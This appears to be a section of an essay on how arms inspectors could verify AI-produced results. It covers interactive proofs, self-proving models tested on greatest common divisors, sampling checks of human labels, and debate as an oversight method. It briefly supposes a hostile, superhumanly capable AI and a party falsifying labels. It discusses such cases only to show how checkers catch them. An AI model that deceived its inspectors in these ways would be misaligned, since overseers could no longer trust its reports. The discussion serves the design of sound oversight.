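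Under Shamir's theorem, the honest prover may need an impossible amount of computing power, even for fairly easy problems. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, removed this obstacle for a large class of calculations with a protocol called GKR, which applies sumcheck layer by layer. The honest prover's work is at most a fixed power of the size of the original calculation, and the checker's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers. For a trillion operations in 1,000 layers, the checker's work grows with the number of layers and with the logarithm of the number of operations, which is only about 40.

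In its interactive form, GKR is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. An inspector could therefore use it to check calculations by an AI system that was hostile and far more capable than any human. Programmers have begun to build such protocols into practical tools. *iSMC* (2026), for example, adds interactive certification to a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. But all these methods require an exact mathematical description of the calculation.

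### Models that prove their own answers

A language model's answers normally come with no guarantee that they are correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give an answer and then prove it to a checker, which people write by hand for one type of question. The checker is sound for every question of that type and every possible model, so a badly trained model may fail to prove correct answers but can't get the checker to accept wrong ones.

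They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and a model can prove this by supplying the numbers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 84x + 30y for any integers x and y. If the model gives an x and y that make this sum 6, no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, no x and y would make the sum 3, because the sum is always a multiple of 6.

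Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They compared four ways of training it:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards whenever the checker accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also showed intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

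The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than its examples contained, so it did not simply learn to copy the steps.

At the rates in the last row, the model would prove 960 of 1,000 answers. Another 26 would be correct but lack a valid proof, and 14 would be wrong. The checker would reject all 40, and the inspector couldn't tell which of them were correct. The ordinary model would get only 2 answers wrong, but the inspector couldn't tell which 2. For an arms inspector, the model that proves its answers is clearly better, but an agreement would have to state what happens when an honest prover's proof fails.

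However, each type of question needed a separately trained model. The checker also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, and none exists for "dangerous research".

### Questions that need human judgement

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study calculations that consult a source no one can describe mathematically, such as human judgement. They cite a proof that no efficient method can verify all such calculations, but show that a checker can verify those whose results would stay the same if a small share of the judgements were wrong.

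Suppose an agreement classed a research programme as dangerous if experts would call more than 10 per cent of its experiments hazardous. An AI system labels 100,000 experiments and reports that 7 per cent are hazardous. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols would then work as follows:

1. The AI system puts all the experiments and their labels under a Merkle root.
2. It proves that the labels under that root lead to the reported verdict.
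3. The inspector picks experiments at random, and human experts label them again.

If the true share is above 10 per cent, more than 3 per cent of the labels must be false. If the experts checked 152 experiments, they would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false label, and they would not have to see the other 99,848.

The method fails if a single hazardous experiment makes the whole programme dangerous. One false label could then change the verdict, so the experts would have to check all 100,000. The same problem arises with a ban on a particular type of experiment, because a single experiment would violate it.

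Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider what happens when the two sides' experts disagree, as they often do about safety and ethics. Suppose their scores, from 0 to 1, can differ completely in a share ρ of cases and by at most γ in the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

The protocol works only if the gap between claims it should accept and claims it should reject is more than 2κ. With ρ = 2 per cent and γ = 1 per cent, κ is about 3 per cent, so the gap must be more than 6 percentage points. In the example, the reported 7 per cent is only 3 points below the limit, so honest disagreement alone would prevent the protocol from certifying the verdict.

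If the two sides mostly agree, the protocols save the inspector a lot of work. Measuring the share of hazardous experiments to within 5 percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence, takes about 660 expert labels, which the company can supply. To shift the result by another 5 points, the company would have to falsify about 33 of them, and the inspector's experts would have a 99 per cent chance of catching this by rechecking only 90.

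All these protocols assume that the inspector knows which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe. Judging whether a research programme is dangerous is probably such a task, because an expert would consider how the experiments fit together and what they might lead to, and nobody has reduced this judgement to a fixed list of questions.

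AI researchers have proposed debate for such tasks, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Rival governments could supply natural opponents. Using two provers also has some theoretical support. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) recalls the original intuition that an inspector "can check the provers against each other", as with suspects covering up a crime.

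But debate requires more trust than a certificate does. Chen and colleagues point out that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also has to assume that human judges reliably reward correct answers. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point. Adding judges would reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not of a bias they all share. The opposing system would also need access to the evidence, which the inspected state wants to keep secret.

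### Does trust only move?

Certificates move trust from the machine verifier to whoever writes the checker. The checker is much easier to trust because it is small and public, and because each government can write its own version. If the two versions disagree about a certificate, programmers can find the step where they differ.

The two governments don't need to share any hardware either, because each can check a certificate on its own chips. *If you can't trust then verify* says that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of talks, but each felt safe enough with its domestic chips.

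Independent versions are much less useful for machine verifiers. Each government could train its own verifier and run it on the same committed evidence. But if the verdicts differed, there would be no single faulty step to find, and either government might have trained its model to rule in that government's favor. The governments could agree to accept a verdict only when both models reached it, but they would then probably get no verdict in the cases that mattered most.

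The second objection is that officials who can't follow the mathematics must still trust experts. That is true, but each government can use its own experts. Most arms control between two states already works this way. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements. Rival experts who examine the same certificate should also reach the same conclusion, whereas they are much less likely to agree on whether a research programme is dangerous.

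A small country may not have enough cryptographers of its own. It would then have to trust an ally or an outside body, but it could ask several of them to check the same certificate independently. In agreements among several states, the parties inspected each other in only 53 per cent of the mechanisms, and a treaty organisation or another outside body did the rest.
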